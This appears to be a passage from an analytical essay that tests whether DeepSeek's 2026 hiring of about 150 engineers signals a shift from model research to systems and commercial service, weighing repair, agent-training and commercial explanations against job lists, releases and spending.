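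However, the ranking counts tokens, not revenue. Suppose customers use 4 trillion tokens of a cheap model at $0.10 per million and 1 trillion of an expensive one at $2 per million. The cheap model has four times the usage but brings in $400,000, compared with $2 million for the expensive one.

Chen also said that API prices at Chinese companies are still a fraction of those for premium services abroad, and took this as a sign that revenue has room to grow. The price gap fits badly with the first step of the argument, because customers have little reason to pay several times as much for a model that performs the same. Some may be paying for security or better support, or out of habit, but others are probably paying for ability on hard tasks.

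Moonshot's experience in July supports both sides. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot turned away customers because it lacked capacity, as Chen would expect, but those customers had come for a new model.

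Open-weight models also strengthen the case for systems. Any company with enough machines can sell access to them, and companies selling the same model can compete only on factors such as price, speed and service. Cloutier and colleagues noted that one of these companies, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. DeepSeek publishes its models, so it has to compete with such companies for its own customers.

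Yet model research can also make a company's service faster and cheaper. In its launch announcement, DeepSeek (2026) attributed the September price cut to V4.1-Flash's more efficient architecture. In the Chinese version, it added that the cache of intermediate results is now 437 times smaller than for its first model. Better server software alone could not have achieved that. A company that neglected model research would eventually fall behind on price as well as ability, so the third step separates models from systems too sharply.

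### Does DeepSeek's job list show a turn?

Chen meant systems that deliver models to customers. Of the eight directions in the advertisement, only the API and online services are mainly for customers, while most of the others serve research or training. For example, an engineer who makes DSec's sandboxes start faster helps DeepSeek compete on models.

DeepSeek also went back to advertising research jobs. On 10 September, three days after Cui's post, the Harness team published another notice, and Liu Xiaojie listed deep learning researchers first among the jobs in it. The team was also looking for engineers, product managers, designers, project managers and people for developer relations and product operations. The June drive had included researchers too. The absence of research jobs on 7 September is therefore weak evidence even about Cui's own team, let alone the whole company.

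DeepSeek's reported push to hire for post-training is further evidence against a turn away from models, because this stage of training improves the models themselves. Baijing Lab described post-training as a weakness that DeepSeek was hurrying to correct.

The V4.1-Flash announcement partly supports this report, because DeepSeek wrote that the model's post-training had used reinforcement learning on a larger scale than before. That work must have started well before September, so the company was already investing in post-training when it advertised the 150 engineering jobs.

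One job advertisement is weak evidence of a company's strategy, especially when an engineering manager publishes it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that DeepSeek would publish such an advertisement if it were turning from models to systems, and a 60% chance if it were just growing fast. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should raise their estimate of a turn only from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. The 80% and 60% figures are guesses, but they would have to be much further apart for the advertisement to settle the question.

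Wang's description of DeepSeek is more convincing than the claim about the industry. Wang said the company was building up engineering, operations and enterprise service, which had been thin. In June, a person close to DeepSeek told Jiang Fan that more than half of its staff of under 200 worked on algorithms. If 100 out of 200 people did, adding 150 engineers would reduce their share to 29%, even if no researchers left.

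Zimubang had drawn a similar distinction in June, saying that making a strong model takes good research judgement and efficient training, while offering it to many people also takes enough computing power, stable systems and teams that work well together. Hiring people for systems and applications doesn't mean DeepSeek has lost interest in making strong models.

### Are other AI companies hiring in the same way?

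Wang named no companies and gave no figures for the tilt towards engineering. Moonshot has reportedly stayed at about 300 people, and Zhipu has grown slowly to about 1,000. Neither these headcounts nor the professional network Maimai's figures on AI job growth separate engineers from researchers.

Moonshot's case fits poorly with Wang's argument. If systems decide who wins, a company should most want engineers when it has more customers than it can serve. Moonshot was in that position in July, yet its team apparently did not grow. This does not refute Wang, because Moonshot could have rented more machines instead or replaced people who left with engineers, but it shows that a leading Chinese company can respond to a surge in demand without a hiring drive like DeepSeek's.

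The evidence from American companies is no clearer. OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands of people, many more than model research alone requires, and their models also lead the rankings. They appear to compete on both models and systems. But the size of their workforces doesn't show whether their hiring has recently shifted from models to systems.

Testing Wang's claim would require comparing job advertisements from the same companies in 2025 and 2026, with research, engineering and commercial jobs counted separately. Even a clear shift toward engineering jobs wouldn't necessarily mean that companies were competing less on models. If a company grew from 100 researchers and 100 engineers to 150 researchers and 400 engineers, the engineers' share would rise from 50% to 73%, but the company would also have 50% more researchers.

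### Repair, better agents or commercial service?

The openings have three plausible explanations. Long thought DeepSeek was hiring to fix systems that could no longer meet demand. The company could also be hiring to train better agents. Or it could be turning to commercial service, as Chen and Wang believed.

Some journalists combined these explanations. In *DeepSeek再度扩张！大规模招聘150人* (2026), The Paper described the hiring as a response to bottlenecks caused by growth, and took the lack of research jobs to mean that DeepSeek was speeding up commercialisation.

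Each explanation leads to different expectations about what DeepSeek would do next.

| Explanation | Later job lists | Releases | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | More server-side and maintenance engineers | Few new services until the old ones are reliable | Spare machines, test environments and redesigned systems |
| Better agents | Researchers, evaluators and people who produce training data | Frequent new models with stronger agent skills | Sandboxes and chips for training |
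| Commercial service | Product, sales and customer support staff | New paid services and partnerships | Machines for serving customers |

This is a loose test, because such expectations are easier to write down after the events than before. DeepSeek had also been working on some of the autumn's releases long before it advertised the jobs, so those releases show the company's aims rather than the new engineers' achievements.

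**Repair** is the explanation with the most direct evidence, since Cui gave it as the reason for the hiring and knows the systems better than any outsider. The further call for DSec engineers in late September, the 15 October outage and DeepSeek's promise of an overhaul also fit it well.

The releases fit less well with a focus on repair, since DeepSeek added new paid services in October and November. A company mainly concerned with repair would probably have waited, because every new service puts more load on the same systems. The spending is also hard to check, since DeepSeek doesn't publish what it pays for spare machines or test environments.

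The goal of building **better agents** best explains the later job lists. In late November, after its 10 September notice, DeepSeek advertised openings for two agent teams. Staff on the computer-use team would judge the quality of agents' work in real desktop environments, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek recruits for office and computer-use AI agent teams* (2026). IT Home reported that they would also be responsible for improving the model's own abilities. This work includes some product development but no repair.

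DeepSeek's releases also suggest that it still thinks models make a difference. It updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October, five weeks after launch, and TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) listed improvements in reasoning, coding, agent tasks and visual understanding. DeepSeek also describes V4.1-Flash as the smallest model in a new family, with a design that it can scale up to larger models.

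Spending is the weak point of this explanation. DeepSeek reportedly wants its 160,000 Huawei chips for inference, not training. Some of the chips could in principle serve agent training, because reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference when the model generates every step of every rollout, but no report says that DeepSeek intends this.

DeepSeek's new paid services and reported chip order support the **commercial service** explanation more strongly than its advertisement for 150 engineers does. DeepSeek was already preparing for more capacity in August, when it was recruiting people to plan, build and test data centres, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek Expands Hiring for AI Data-Center Infrastructure* (2026).

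DeepSeek also has commercial partners. Tencent, the largest outside investor in DeepSeek's first funding round, added V4.1-Flash to its WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy products on the day the model was released. Liu Xiaojie reported that Tencent advertised this as an exclusive joint launch in China, with a two-week discount. The developer relations and product jobs of 10 September also suggest DeepSeek wants to win and keep customers.

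Prices are less useful as evidence. The steep rise in August fits a company that wants to earn more, and the cut in September fits one that wants more customers, but a commercial company might want either. Wang's account also suggests that DeepSeek would hire sales staff, because a provider of enterprise services normally needs people to sell to large customers and look after them. Press reports on its recruitment since June do not mention any sales jobs.

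The three explanations are compatible, and one engineer's work could fit all of them. Rewriting DSec's storage software might remove a bottleneck, give the next model more varied practice and so make the agent that DeepSeek sells more reliable.

Harness illustrates how closely these aims are connected. DeepSeek specially trained V4.1-Flash for different configurations of Harness, Liu Xiaojie reported, citing the company's announcement. The model should therefore work better in DeepSeek's own product than a general ranking would suggest. To match this, a rival would need both a model it had trained itself and a harness suited to that model, so better servers or a better model alone would not be enough.
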